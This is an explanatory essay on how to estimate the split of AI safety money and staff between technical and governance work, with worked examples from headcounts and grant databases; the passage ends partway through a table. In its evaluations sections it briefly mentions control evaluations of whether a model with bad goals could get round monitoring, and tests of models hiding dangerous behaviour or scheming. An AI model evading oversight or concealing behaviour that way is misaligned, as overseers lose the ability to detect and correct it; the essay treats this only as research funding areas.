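# Why the split between technical and governance work in AI safety is hard to measure

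## What is being measured, and how an error changes the result

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It includes two broad kinds of work, technical and governance. Technical work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems themselves safer or better understood. Examples are alignment (getting a system to do what its makers and users intend), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model) and robustness (keeping a model reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions). Governance work is research, advice, advocacy and rule-making about how people develop and use AI, including policy, law and standards.

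Donors and people choosing a career often ask how the field's resources are divided between technical and governance work, usually because they want to know which is more neglected. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Stephen McAleese (2022) wrote that the value of extra work in an area is proportional to how neglected the area is. Someone who accepts this and believes that technical researchers outnumber governance researchers three to one has a reason to favour governance. If the true ratio is nearer one to one, that reason is much weaker.

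The quantity at issue is the technical share,

S = T / (T + G),

where T stands for technical resources and G for governance resources, both in the same unit and for the same period. The arithmetic could hardly be simpler. Filling in T and G is harder, because neither definition has a sharp edge: evaluations (tests of what AI models can do or tend to do), technical AI governance (technical analysis and tools that serve governance, such as methods for auditing models) and field-building (training, fellowships, offices, events and career support that bring people into the field) could each go on either side. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, for instance, includes scholarships and career advice under governance.

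The measured split can also depend on what counts as AI safety. McAleese counted only work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and left out the safety of self-driving cars and bias in AI systems. The Center for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) covered organisations with an explicit aim of reducing the risk from machine superintelligence. This excluded mainstream computer science on verification and control, as well as near-term AI policy. A wider definition would add both technical and policy work, but not necessarily in the same ratio as the work already counted.

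### Units and raw material

Estimates measure the split in money, staff or organisations. Those that use money have to count either commitments or spending in each year. A commitment is money promised to a recipient, often over several years, and it can be made long before the money is spent. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, awarded a round of AI safety grants in 2015. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* assumed that the grantees spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. A count of commitments therefore puts the whole round in 2015, while a count of spending puts none of it in that year.

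Staff counts use full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time or several part-timers whose hours add up to the same amount. Counting organisations is easiest but least informative, because a one-person organisation counts as much as an institute of fifty.

Measures of funding rely mostly on databases of itemised grants, which list each grant's recipient and amount. One such database is Trace, run by the funding platform Manifund. *Announcing Trace* (2026) reports that it launched with $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders, with rough estimates, marked as such, where no public figure existed. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) instead gives annual totals by funder, many of them best guesses. The largest for 2025 is $409 million from Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until November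 2025. Splitting such a total into technical and governance work requires data on the individual grants.

Even an itemised grant can be hard to classify as technical or governance work if it is for general support, which the recipient may spend on any of its activities. Two of the larger Open Philanthropy grants of 2023 listed in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (updated in 2025) were for general support: $6.9 million to the research group Epoch AI and $4.0 million to the Center for AI Safety. Published budgets help, but they cover everything an organisation does. For organisations that also did other work, the 2017 estimate relied on guesses about what proportion of their projects concerned AI safety. Headcounts start from staff pages and LinkedIn.

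### Two published datasets

McAleese repeated his headcount three years later in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He listed technical and non-technical organisations separately and gave each one a founding year, a category and a number of FTEs. He found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. He based the FTE numbers on team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and describes the final number in each row as an "intuitive guess". His totals are 604 FTEs at 67 active technical organisations and 500 FTEs at 49 non-technical ones, which he rounds to 600 and 500 FTEs. (The non-technical table printed with the post has 45 organisations and 489 FTEs.) The technical share is 54.7% by staff and 57.8% by organisations.

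His 2022 count used a similar method and estimated 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, rounded to 300 and 100. The technical share was therefore 76%, or 75% using the rounded figures. The bounds were wide, at 99 to 558 technical researchers and 41 to 203 non-technical ones. In both years, "non-technical" covers more than governance. The 2022 definition included "meta-level work" such as the estimate itself, and the 2025 list includes forecasters and a group that supports whistleblowers.

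A dataset compiled in 2026 lists events rather than organisations. It covers 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including foundings, publications and grants, and records the year, actor, research direction and source of each, plus the amount where money is involved. The compiler keeps itemised grants ($763.6 million in 79 grants) separate from donors' annual totals, venture capital and pledges, because adding them together would count the same dollars more than once. The choice of series matters a good deal, since Open Philanthropy's funding is $176.8 million in itemised grants but about $304.5 million in annual totals.

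The event dataset records $24.6 million for technical safety and $18.4 million for governance in 2023, a technical share of 57.2%. Neither figure includes field-building, which the dataset treats as a separate direction and which received more in itemised grants over the whole period than any other direction. The compiler does not state which series the two 2023 figures come from. They add up to $43.0 million, close to the $46 million that *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates Open Philanthropy alone spent on AI safety that year, so they may reflect one large funder's spending better than the field's.

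### Three kinds of error

Suppose a field has 100 units of resources (dollars or people), 60 technical and 40 governance, so the true technical share is 60%. Someone counting them can put a unit on the wrong side, count it twice or miss it. The table shows the technical share after mistakes of the first two kinds, and then after someone finds 50 units that the original count of 100 missed.

| Case | T | G | Total | S |
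|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct count of 100 units | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |
| 10 technical units filed under governance | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 governance units filed under technical | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70% |
| 10 technical units counted twice | 70 | 40 | 110 | 63.6% |
| 10 governance units counted twice | 60 | 50 | 110 | 54.5% |
| 50 missing units added, 90% technical | 105 | 45 | 150 | 70% |
| 50 missing units added, 60% technical | 90 | 60 | 150 | 60% |

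Misfiling distorts S the most per unit. It moves work from one side to the other without changing the total, so S shifts by the misfiled amount divided by the total. Misfiling 10 units out of 100 shifts S by 10 percentage points. Because the total is still correct, comparing it with someone else's total will not reveal the mistake.

Double counting changes the share less, because a duplicate adds to the total as well as to its own side. The effect is larger when the duplicate is on the smaller side. Ten duplicate governance units shift the share by 5.5 points here, and ten duplicate technical units shift it by 3.6. The first version of McAleese's 2025 count listed Apart Research, a technical group, twice, at 10 and 40 FTEs. After a reader noticed, McAleese kept a single row of 30, and the active technical total fell from 620 to 604. With 500 FTEs on the other side, the correction lowers S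 from 55.4% to 54.7%, a small change compared with the other uncertainties in the count.

Omission needs a formula. Let K be the resources that someone counted, S their technical share, U the resources that the count missed and u the technical share of U. The share of the whole is then

S' = (S·K + u·U) / (K + U).

In the example K is 100, S is 60%, U is 50 and u is 90%, which gives (60 + 45)/150, or 70%. The original count was accurate about everything in it and still 10 points too low. Subtracting S from both sides shows where the shift comes from:

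S' − S = (u − S) · U / (K + U).

An omission matters when the missing part is a large fraction of the whole and differs in make-up from the part already counted. If either the fraction or the difference is near zero, the share barely changes. The formula also works for duplicates if U is negative, so it covers every correction except the one for misfiling.

In McAleese's two headcounts, the technical share falls from 76% in 2022 to 55% in 2025. But ten organisations in the 2025 non-technical table, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society, have founding dates of 2021 or earlier and are missing from the 2022 table. Together they account for 107 FTEs. Adding them to the 2022 count at their 2025 size (K = 363, U = 107, u = 0) lowers the 2022 share from 76% to 59%. This overstates the correction, since some of the ten were surely smaller in 2022 and that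 year's technical list also had gaps. Still, a good part of the apparent shift towards governance could come from a change in which organisations were listed. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is on both lists, went from 4 FTEs to 25.

The 2023 grant figures are vulnerable to the same problem. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts AI safety grants that year at about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. That is roughly $80 million in all, without adjusting for money that passed between them. If the event dataset's $43.0 million is part of that sum, the dataset leaves out about $37 million. The published technical share is 57%, but it would fall to 31% if all the missing money went to governance work and rise to 77% if it all went to technical work. Neither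 extreme is likely, but narrowing the range requires information about the missing grants.

### Errors that leave the share alone

In the last row of the table, the count missed a third of the field, so the total is a third too low. The share is still exactly right because the missing units had the same make-up as the rest. An error that affects both sides in the same proportion changes the total but not the share. A poor estimate of the field's size can therefore still give a fair estimate of its split, and an accurate total is not evidence that the split is accurate.

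Real errors probably don't affect both counts equally. A reader of McAleese's 2025 post observed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true technical count might be 50 to 100% higher than the current figure. McAleese replied that part of the drift came from a change in his model, which now assumes that every organisation has had its present size since the year it was founded. If the reader was right and governance staff are undercounted by the same factor, S stays at 54.7%. If only technical staff are undercounted, T is between 906 and 1,208 and S is between 64% and 71%. In 2022 McAleese thought his technical figure was more accurate than his governance figure, because technical research is more clearly defined and he had put more effort into counting it, and a difference in accuracy between the two counts can change S.

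Estimates from about the same date bear this out. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2023) combined three sources. One gave mean figures of 580 technical and 100 governance FTEs, while another, McAleese's 2022 list after some re-sorting, gave 267 and 81. The larger total is nearly twice the smaller, and its technical share is 85% rather than 77%, because 313 of the 332 additional FTEs are technical. Until December 2022, 80,000 Hours had published a figure of 300 FTEs, about two thirds of them technical. In a note reproduced in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, it attributed the revision to a better estimate, not to any notable change in the number of researchers. Estimates of the technical share therefore ranged from about 67% to 85% for practically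 the same workforce.

### Why money and staff give different shares

Perfect data would not bring the money share and the staff share together, because people do not all cost the same. Let s be the technical share of staff and r the average cost of a technical FTE divided by that of a governance FTE. The technical share of money is then

r·s / (r·s + 1 − s).

With 60 technical and 40 governance staff and equal costs per person, technical work accounts for 60% of both staff and money. If a technical FTE costs twice as much as a governance FTE, the technical share of money rises to 120/160, or 75%, while its share of staff stays at 60%. At the same cost ratio, McAleese's technical staff share of 54.7% gives a money share of 71%.

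Costs per employee can easily differ by that much. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* used the tax returns of two technical non-profits to compare their total expenses with wages. Expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, so at equal wages a Redwood employee cost about twice as much. The expenses on top of wages include offices, travel and computing. Computing probably explains much of the gap, since Redwood experiments on machine-learning models while the institute's research was largely mathematical. Pay also varies. The overview estimated median gross salaries of $150,000 at the start-up Conjecture, $200,000 at DeepMind, $290,000 at OpenAI and $360,000 at Anthropic. None of these figures is for governance staff, so the value of r for the whole field remains a guess, and it will change with computing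 budgets.

In a small field, one person changing jobs can shift the money share without changing the staff share. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* gave the example of a researcher whose cost in a money count rises roughly tenfold after leaving a thinly funded non-profit for OpenAI. In the field of 100, at one unit of money per person, that move raises technical spending from 60 to 69 and the technical share of money from 60% to 63.3%. The technical share of staff stays at 60%, and the researcher may be doing the same work as before.

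For the same reason, the similarity between the 57% in the 2023 grant figures and the 55% in the 2025 headcount is weak evidence that either is right. The headcount includes safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose salaries come from their employers and so don't appear in grant databases.

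## Sorting evaluations, technical governance and field-building

Most grants and employees are easy to classify. Proving how neural networks learn is technical work, for example, and writing a briefing on liability law is governance work. Evaluations, technical AI governance and field-building are harder to classify, and they receive too much money to be sorted by intuition. The compiler of the event dataset filed $326.1 million of itemised grants under field-building and about $96.7 million under evaluations. Together these make up 62% of the $680.0 million in grants that have a research direction in the dataset.

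### Four sorting rules

An estimator can sort by method, by intended user, by risk pathway or by the funder's own label.

Sorting by method classifies computer science, engineering and mathematics as technical work, and law, economics, political science and advocacy as governance work. Sorting by intended user classifies work as technical if the engineers who build a model will act on the results, and as governance if the regulators, legislators and executives who make decisions about the model will.

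The risk pathway is the way successful work would reduce harm. By this criterion, technical work changes the AI system, while governance work changes what people build, release or permit. Sorting by pathway usually gives the same result as sorting by intended user, but not always. For example, a test run by a company's engineers may affect only the decision whether to release a model, which makes it technical by user but governance by pathway.

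Using the funder's label is quickest because it only requires copying a category from a grant database or from the call for proposals that led to the grant.

### Three projects under each rule

Cybench is a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, made up of cybersecurity problems, the hardest of which take people days to solve. In its 2025 call for proposals on evaluations, Open Philanthropy gave it as an example of a benchmark that the British and American AI safety institutes used to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release. Cybench's method is technical, and its users include both governments and AI developers. Its pathway is governance, because a score doesn't change the model and matters only if someone acts on it. Open Philanthropy made much the same point about "if-then commitments", in which developers promise to take a specific step, such as pausing training, if a model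 reaches a certain level of capability, because these promises depend on accurate evaluations. The funder's label doesn't show whether the work is technical or governance, because the evaluations call was separate from its technical and governance calls.

A compute-verification project would be classified differently. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists the verification of computing workloads as an unsolved problem. A solution would let an outside party check a developer's claims about what it ran on its chips. The work requires cryptography and hardware engineering, so it is technical by method. But regulators and parties to agreements need it, and it reduces risk by making rules enforceable, so it is governance by both of those criteria. A funder would probably label it governance too, since Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI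 governance gives "compute governance" as an example of work it covers.

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a training programme that teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want technical jobs in alignment. Running a course is neither research nor policy work, but ARENA's subject, its trainees' future employers and its intended effect on risk are all technical. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £845,790 (about $1.04 million) to ARENA and filed it under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", a category that is neither technical nor governance.

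| Rule | Cybench | Compute verification | ARENA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Technical | Technical | Technical, going by what it teaches |
| Intended user | Both | Governance | Technical |
| Risk pathway | Governance | Governance | Technical, if trainees take the planned jobs |
| Funder's label | Evaluations | Governance | Capacity building |

Sorting by method puts all three projects on the technical side. It also tends to give the highest technical share for any set of grants, because many projects use technical methods for governance ends and few use non-technical methods for technical ends. A philosopher's work on what values to give a model might be one of those few.

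The right sorting rule depends on the question. A donor who wants to know which way of reducing risk gets the least money should sort by pathway. A machine-learning graduate who wants to know where engineers are scarce should sort by method, because a compute-verification group and an interpretability group may be hiring the same people. Sorting by pathway or user is difficult because an outsider often has to guess at these from a one-line grant description, and two careful people will sometimes guess differently.

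Using funders' labels avoids the guessing, but the labels are less consistent than they look. Open Philanthropy has counted scholarships and career advice as governance in one account of its grants, and ARENA as capacity building in its database. Coefficient Giving also accepted training programmes under its governance call, so two similar courses could carry different labels because they applied to different calls. It let applicants cover several subject areas but told them to choose one primary type of proposal (research, training, general support or other) and not to worry much about the choice: "just select the one that seems like the best fit". That is sensible advice for applicants, but any later total of grants by type depends on those quick choices.

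An estimator has to apply the same rule to every row. Sorting evaluations by method and compute verification by user produces a share with no clear meaning, even if each choice seems natural on its own.

### Technical AI governance

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues give the fullest account of technical AI governance, the category that the sorting rules disagree about most. They define AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI, and technical AI governance as the part that draws on the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields.

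"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" describes three ways technical work can help governance. It can identify where governance is needed, for example by tracking progress in video generation to predict the risk from deepfakes. It can also inform decisions, such as whether to require developers to register or to disclose information, since the better choice may depend on technical details. Finally, it can add to the policy options. Reliable methods for testing a model without seeing its inner workings would make outside audits more thorough, and so make safety requirements easier to enforce.

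"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" sorts problems into a grid of six capacities and four targets. The capacities are assessment, access, verification, security, operationalisation (turning legal and ethical aims into technical standards) and ecosystem monitoring. The targets are the things people apply those capacities to, namely data, computing hardware, models and algorithms, and deployment. Evaluations fall under the assessment of models, and checks on where a chip is and what it is running fall under the verification of hardware.

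The whole grid falls within AI governance. It excludes technical work that directly improves the safety or robustness of AI systems, except where that work supports governance. Because this rule sorts work by purpose, it doesn't settle where to put a technique that serves both purposes. The catalogue lists machine unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a trained model, as a security problem. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research includes "robust unlearning" among its 21 research areas. Two teams could therefore run the same unlearning experiments and have one counted as governance work and the other as technical safety work.

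Coefficient Giving's governance funding call, which closed on 25 January 2026, included technical AI governance as one of its six subject areas. The examples it gave for that area were compute governance, model evaluations, safety and security standards for developers, cybersecurity for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and transparency methods that preserve privacy. The call also listed model evaluations under policies for frontier companies. A benchmark funded through this call would therefore count as governance if sorted by the funder's label, but as technical if sorted by method.

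Headcounts usually classify people who do technical governance by their employer's category. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* has co-authors who worked at MIT's computer science laboratory and at the Centre for the Governance of AI, among many other places. McAleese's 2025 count treats all 40 FTEs at the Centre as non-technical, and neither of his tables has a category for technical governance. Sorting people by method instead would change the technical share only modestly, unless many of those counted as non-technical do technical governance. The share would rise by 0.9 percentage points if 10 of the Centre's 40 people do such work, and by 4.4 points if a tenth of everyone in the non-technical table does.

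### Evaluations in one funder's grants

In October 2024 an analyst spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's public grant list to see what its technical safety money was paying for. The analyst kept the grants in the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", marked each one as policy or non-policy, and counted all the non-policy grants as technical. The analyst then divided the technical grants into subjects such as evaluations and benchmarking, interpretability, robustness and field-building.

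The technical grants for 2024 totaled $28 million, of which about $19 million (68%) was for evaluations and benchmarking. Most of that came from a single call for benchmarks of AI agents. Excluding evaluations, technical funding fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million for 2024, a drop of 83% in two years. Including evaluations would make the 2024 projection about three times as large.

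The analysis gives no total for policy grants, but moving evaluations to the governance side would reduce the technical share to 32% of its original value whatever that total is. If governance grants total G million dollars, the technical share is 28/(28 + G) before the move and 9/(28 + G) after it. With $28 million of governance grants, for example, Open Philanthropy's technical share would fall from 50% to 16%, or to 24% (9/37) if evaluations were left out altogether.

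The 68% may be unreliable, because the analyst classified most grants from their names alone, looked further only occasionally, and warned that there were "definitely errors". A name such as "General Support" doesn't describe the work, and because the analyst sorted grants into policy and everything else, any grant with an uninformative name counts as technical by default. But benchmark grants from a dedicated call are easy to recognise, so the evaluations figure is probably more reliable than the figures for smaller subjects.

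Incomplete coverage may be a larger problem. The compiler of the event dataset also found about $28 million of technical grants for 2024 in Open Philanthropy's database, but noted that the organisation's own figure was about $50 million. Evaluations made up 68% of the grants found. In the extreme case that none of the missing $22 million went to evaluations, their share of the full total would be 38%.

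### Evaluations in the 2025 headcount

Three rows in McAleese's technical table, totalling 100 FTEs, have the category "Evals". METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has 31. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, has 19, and the UK government's AI Security Institute has 50.

The tables as first printed list 620 active technical FTEs and 489 non-technical ones, a technical share of 55.9%. Reclassifying the three rows as non-technical changes the counts to 520 and 589 and lowers the share to 46.9%. With the corrected totals of 604 and 500, the same reclassification lowers the share from 54.7% to 45.7%. In both cases, the share falls by nine points and technical FTEs go from a majority to a minority.

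| Treatment of the 100 FTEs | Technical | Non-technical | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical, as printed | 620 | 489 | 55.9% |
| Only the AI Security Institute moved | 570 | 539 | 51.4% |
| All left out | 520 | 489 | 51.5% |
| All moved to governance | 520 | 589 | 46.9% |

A strict reading of the intended-user rule might suggest moving only the AI Security Institute, since it works for a government. Moving it alone halves the effect. Leaving out all evaluators gives nearly the same share, because it removes 100 FTEs from both the total and the technical side.

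The count includes other evaluators besides these 100. A reader who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence pointed out that one of its groups mainly does technical evaluation and benchmarking, and advises policymakers based on that work. The Centre's 25 FTEs are in the non-technical table because McAleese sorted by organisation, which put evaluators at a specialist testing group in the technical table and those at a broad university centre in the non-technical one. Sorting consistently by method would move some of the Centre's staff to the technical table, although the reader thought that perhaps only a quarter of the Centre's work was relevant to advanced AI.

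### Whether evaluations are technical work

The definition of technical work used here includes research that improves understanding of AI systems, which covers both evaluations and interpretability. Nobody proposes moving interpretability to the governance side, even though explaining a model does not by itself make it safer. Anyone who excludes evaluations from technical work because measuring a system does not fix it has to explain why interpretability should still count.

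Some evaluations are also part of building the safety technique. Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call starred control evaluations as a favourite topic. These test whether a model with bad goals could get round the systems that constrain and monitor it. One team tries to make a system reliably follow a safety specification, another looks for cases where it fails, and the first can use those failures to improve the system without a regulator ever needing to see the results. The same call included tests of whether a model can hide dangerous behaviour. It would be hard to justify classifying this work as governance on any basis except a funder's label, and Open Philanthropy labelled it technical.

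The case against counting evaluations as technical work is strongest for tests of dangerous capabilities. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a survey of the field's research programmes, includes evaluations but describes them as "arguably not itself safety work but a useful input". Under the alignment problems they could help to solve, it lists "none; a barometer for risk". The benefits it describes come through governance, since evaluations would show companies and regulators sooner which security measures they need, and it says regulation is impossible without them. The survey estimates that over 100 full-time equivalents work on evaluations, in line with McAleese's figure, though each entry took only about an hour to compile.

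The analyst who sorted Open Philanthropy's grants feared that the emphasis on evaluations would help people understand when dangerous systems appear without preventing anyone from building them. Whether or not that fear is justified, a donor who reads that a funder spent $28 million on technical safety may wrongly assume that most of it went towards making models safer. All but about $9 million went to measurement.

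One compromise is to split evaluations by what they measure. Tests of what a model can do, such as Cybench, would count as governance work, and tests of whether a safety technique holds up would count as technical work. Open Philanthropy's 2025 calls for proposals were divided roughly this way, with capability benchmarks in the evaluations call and control evaluations in the technical one. The division is less clear for deception, because the evaluations call also included benchmarks for scheming and other abilities that could undermine human oversight, while the technical call included the similar question of whether models can hide dangerous behaviour.

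Where project records exist, splitting an organisation's headcount is still better than assigning all of it to one side. Such records are mostly missing for McAleese's three rows, since each row gives a single number for a whole organisation. Counting evaluations as technical fits the definition and is the simpler default, but anyone who does so should report the 46.9% beside the 55.9%.

### Field-building

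Field-building accounts for $326.1 million of the $680.0 million of classified grants in the event dataset, or 48%. The category covers much more than courses and fellowships, because it includes large government programmes such as the taskforce that became the UK's AI Security Institute. It is still the largest category in the data, and it is neither technical nor governance work, so any statement about the split between the two depends on how the estimator treats it.

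The omission formula shows how much the technical share depends on where field-building money is counted. The other $353.9 million includes forecasting and strategy as well as technical and governance grants, but suppose for simplicity that 60% of it is technical and the rest governance. Counting all the field-building money as governance would give a technical share of 31%, and counting it all as technical would give 79%. The width of that range, 48 points, is field-building's share of the total, so sorting the other grants more accurately would not narrow it.

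The most common treatment is to leave field-building out, as in the event dataset's 2023 figures for technical safety and governance. This is fair if the question is about work already under way and the estimator discloses the exclusion. Over the whole dataset, a share calculated this way covers only 52% of the classified money.

Reporting field-building as a third category accounts for all the money and requires no assumptions about how to divide it, but it leaves no single technical share to quote. With the 60% assumption, the split would be 31% technical, 21% governance and 48% field-building. Readers who want a two-way split will drop the third figure, but they will know they have done so.

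Dividing field-building money by where trainees later work treats it as an investment in the future workforce. Suppose a programme with a grant of $1.04 million trains 40 people, and two years later 24 have technical safety jobs, 6 have governance jobs and 10 have left the field or never entered it. Of the 30 working in the field, 80% do technical work, so dividing the whole grant in that proportion assigns $0.83 million to technical work and $0.21 million to governance. If the cost of training the other 10 is counted in neither category, the amounts fall to $0.62 million and $0.16 million. The technical share of the assigned money is 80% either way, but the second method adds less money to the totals, so the grant has less effect on the technical share of the whole field.

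This method answers the question many donors care about, but it needs placement records for everyone, including those who did not reply to the alumni survey. People who stay in touch with a programme are probably more likely to have taken the sort of job it prepares them for. The records are also not available until years after a grant is made, so the latest grants can't be sorted this way. Some field-building money, such as the launch funding for a government institute, doesn't fund trainees whose careers could be tracked.

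Sometimes the work a grant leads to is as hard to sort as the grant itself. In a payout report for the Long-Term Future Fund, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe a $40,680 grant to Gabriel Mukobi, then a master's student in computer science at Stanford. It paid for nine months of tuition "for technical AI safety research focused on empowering AI governance interventions". The fund's managers treated it as a grant for building skills and a career, and noted that the degree could lead to a doctorate or a job in policy. The grant therefore paid for field-building, but the research it supported was technical in method and meant to serve governance. Mukobi later co-authored *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which also combines technical and governance work.

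Sorting grants by the programme's subject requires only the grant description. ARENA counts as technical, and a policy fellowship funded through Coefficient Giving's governance call counts as governance. But many programmes have no single subject. Coefficient Giving's general capacity-building programme accepts applications in fields including technical alignment, AI governance, information security and economics, according to *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, a machine-written summary on the Effective Altruism website. Offices and conferences often cover several subjects too. Sorting by subject also assumes that people go on to work in the field they studied, but a machine learning course may well produce some of the best-qualified technical advisers in government.

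The next table applies the four treatments to the dataset's totals. The 60% for the rest of the grants and the percentages in the middle column are illustrative assumptions.

| Treatment | Assumption about the $326.1 million | Technical share |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | None | 60.0% |
| Third category | None | 31.2%, beside 20.8% governance and 48.0% field-building |
| Divide by destination | 75% of trainees in safety jobs do technical work | 67.2% |
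| Assign by subject | 50% technical, 20% governance, 30% mixed and left out | 64.5% |

The third category is the best of the four treatments for published figures, because readers can convert it into any of the others but cannot recover it from them. The other three suit narrower questions.

Sorting decisions also affect headcounts, but less. McAleese's technical table includes three organisations that mainly train or house other people's research: the fellowship programme SERI MATS with 20 FTEs, the research centre Constellation with 18, and the London Initiative for AI Safety and its related programmes with 10. Removing these 48 FTEs lowers the technical share from 55.9% to 53.9%, a change of two percentage points, whereas the treatment of field-building can shift the funding figures by 48 points.

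### Grants with more than one purpose

A rule for classifying field-building does not settle how to classify grants and funding rounds that pay for several kinds of work. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments that FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, secured in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. The money was for growing the research team from 15 to more than 30, starting a technical governance division, setting up fellowships for more than 20 people a year, and running more workshops and other events. The announcement does not give separate amounts for these four uses.

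One of the underlying grants narrows this down a little. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* (2025) records $6.65 million over two years for events and field-building. Its title would class it as field-building, and sorting by subject would not assign it to either technical or governance work, because the programme is meant to help build and coordinate "the fields of AI safety research and governance". If this grant is part of the $30 million, as its date suggests, then 22% of the total was for field-building and at least $23 million went to some mixture of research, technical governance, fellowships and perhaps further events.

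The easiest way to classify FAR.AI's $30 million is to count it all as technical, because FAR.AI is a technical organisation. But if the new governance division gets $3 million and the $6.65 million of field-building is kept separate, only $20.35 million is technical. In a field that otherwise has $60 million of technical and $40 million of governance money, the technical share is 69% by the first method and 65% by the second. An error of four points is tolerable for one organisation, but such errors will not average out if people habitually classify mixed funding by the recipient's best-known activity.

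General support grants are even harder to sort, because the funder specifies no purpose. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $625,000 to FAR.AI in December 2022. An analyst can sort such a grant only by looking at the recipient, usually at its main activity, budget or staff.

Classifying an organization as entirely technical, rather than dividing its funding by staff roles, can greatly change the estimated split. Open Philanthropy's two general-support grants of 2023 to Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety came to $10.9 million, all of which counts as technical if an estimator classifies both organizations that way. McAleese's tables give Epoch AI 5 technical and 20 non-technical FTEs, and the Center 5 of each. Dividing the grants in those proportions makes $3.4 million technical and $7.5 million non-technical. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million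 on AI safety that year, so moving $7.5 million out of the technical category lowers the technical share by 16 points, more than reclassifying all 100 evaluators does. The staff numbers are rough guesses for 2025 applied to grants from 2023, so the 16 points indicate the size of the problem but should not be used as a correction.

How funders behave partly justifies dividing by past activity. Coefficient Giving tells applicants for general support that it expects their plans to follow closely from their own earlier successful work, and it steers those planning something new towards project grants. An organisation's recent budget should therefore be a fair guide to how it will spend unrestricted money. It is a less reliable guide for a group that is changing quickly. McAleese counted all of FAR.AI's 15 FTEs as technical in 2025, a few months before the organisation announced its governance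 division.

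## Counting staff who do both kinds of work

An employee can be as hard to classify as a grant. For example, an engineer at a governance think tank might spend three days a week testing models and two days briefing legislators. If staff are counted by main role, she is technical, because testing takes most of her time. If they are counted by share of time, she adds 0.6 of a full-time equivalent to technical work and 0.4 to governance. If they are counted by their employer's label, she is governance regardless of what she does.

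The first two methods require deciding first which tasks are technical. Someone who spends the whole week writing software to verify what a chip is running does one kind of work, and is counted entirely in whichever category that work is assigned to. Only people whose week includes both technical and governance tasks need to be divided between the categories.

### A ten-person team under each rule

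Suppose a governance institute has a team of ten full-time staff who divide their time as follows.

| Staff | Technical time each | Technical FTEs by time | By main role | By employer's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 2.0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | | 5.8 | 7 | 0 |

The technical share of the team is 58% by time, 70% by main role and 0% by the employer's label. If the same ten people worked for a technical organisation, the share by label would be 100%.

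Counting staff by main role rounds each person to 0 or 1, which works well for specialists. If five people spend all their time on technical work, one spends 80% and four spend none, the time count is 5.8 and the main-role count is 6. The method works badly when many people split their time almost evenly. Suppose the time count is again 5.8, but seven people are mainly technical, four of them at 60%. If those four each moved six hours of a 40-hour week to governance, they would drop to 45%. The time count would fall only to 5.2, but the main-role count would fall from 7 to 3.

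Counting people by their main role misplaces at most half an FTE per person, so if a tenth of a field's staff do both kinds of work, the main-role share can differ from the time share by at most 5 percentage points. A share based on employers' labels can be off by nearly 10 points, and by more if the labels also misplace specialists, such as the two full-time engineers in the table.

A worse mistake is to count everyone who does both kinds of work once on each side. Seven of the ten people do some of each, so this would count the team as 9 technical and 8 governance, or 17 FTEs.

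Time shares are the natural choice for a count in FTEs, since an FTE is a measure of time. But they require timesheets or a staff survey, which outsiders rarely have. For a count by main role, job titles on a staff page are usually enough. Classifying staff by their employer's label is acceptable if the organisation does almost only one kind of work.

Managers, accountants and event staff may do neither technical nor governance work. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* reported that about 400 people worked directly on AI risk in 2023 and about 800 worked in complementary roles like these, though the second figure was highly uncertain. Dividing support staff in the same proportion as their colleagues leaves an organisation's technical share unchanged. Counting them all as technical or governance staff according to how their employer is classified gives extra weight to whichever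 side has more support staff.

### Organisations with two rows

McAleese's 2025 count mostly classifies staff by their employer's label, because most organisations have a single row in one of his two tables. Five active organisations have a row in both tables.

| Organisation | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
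| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Epoch AI | 5 | 20 |
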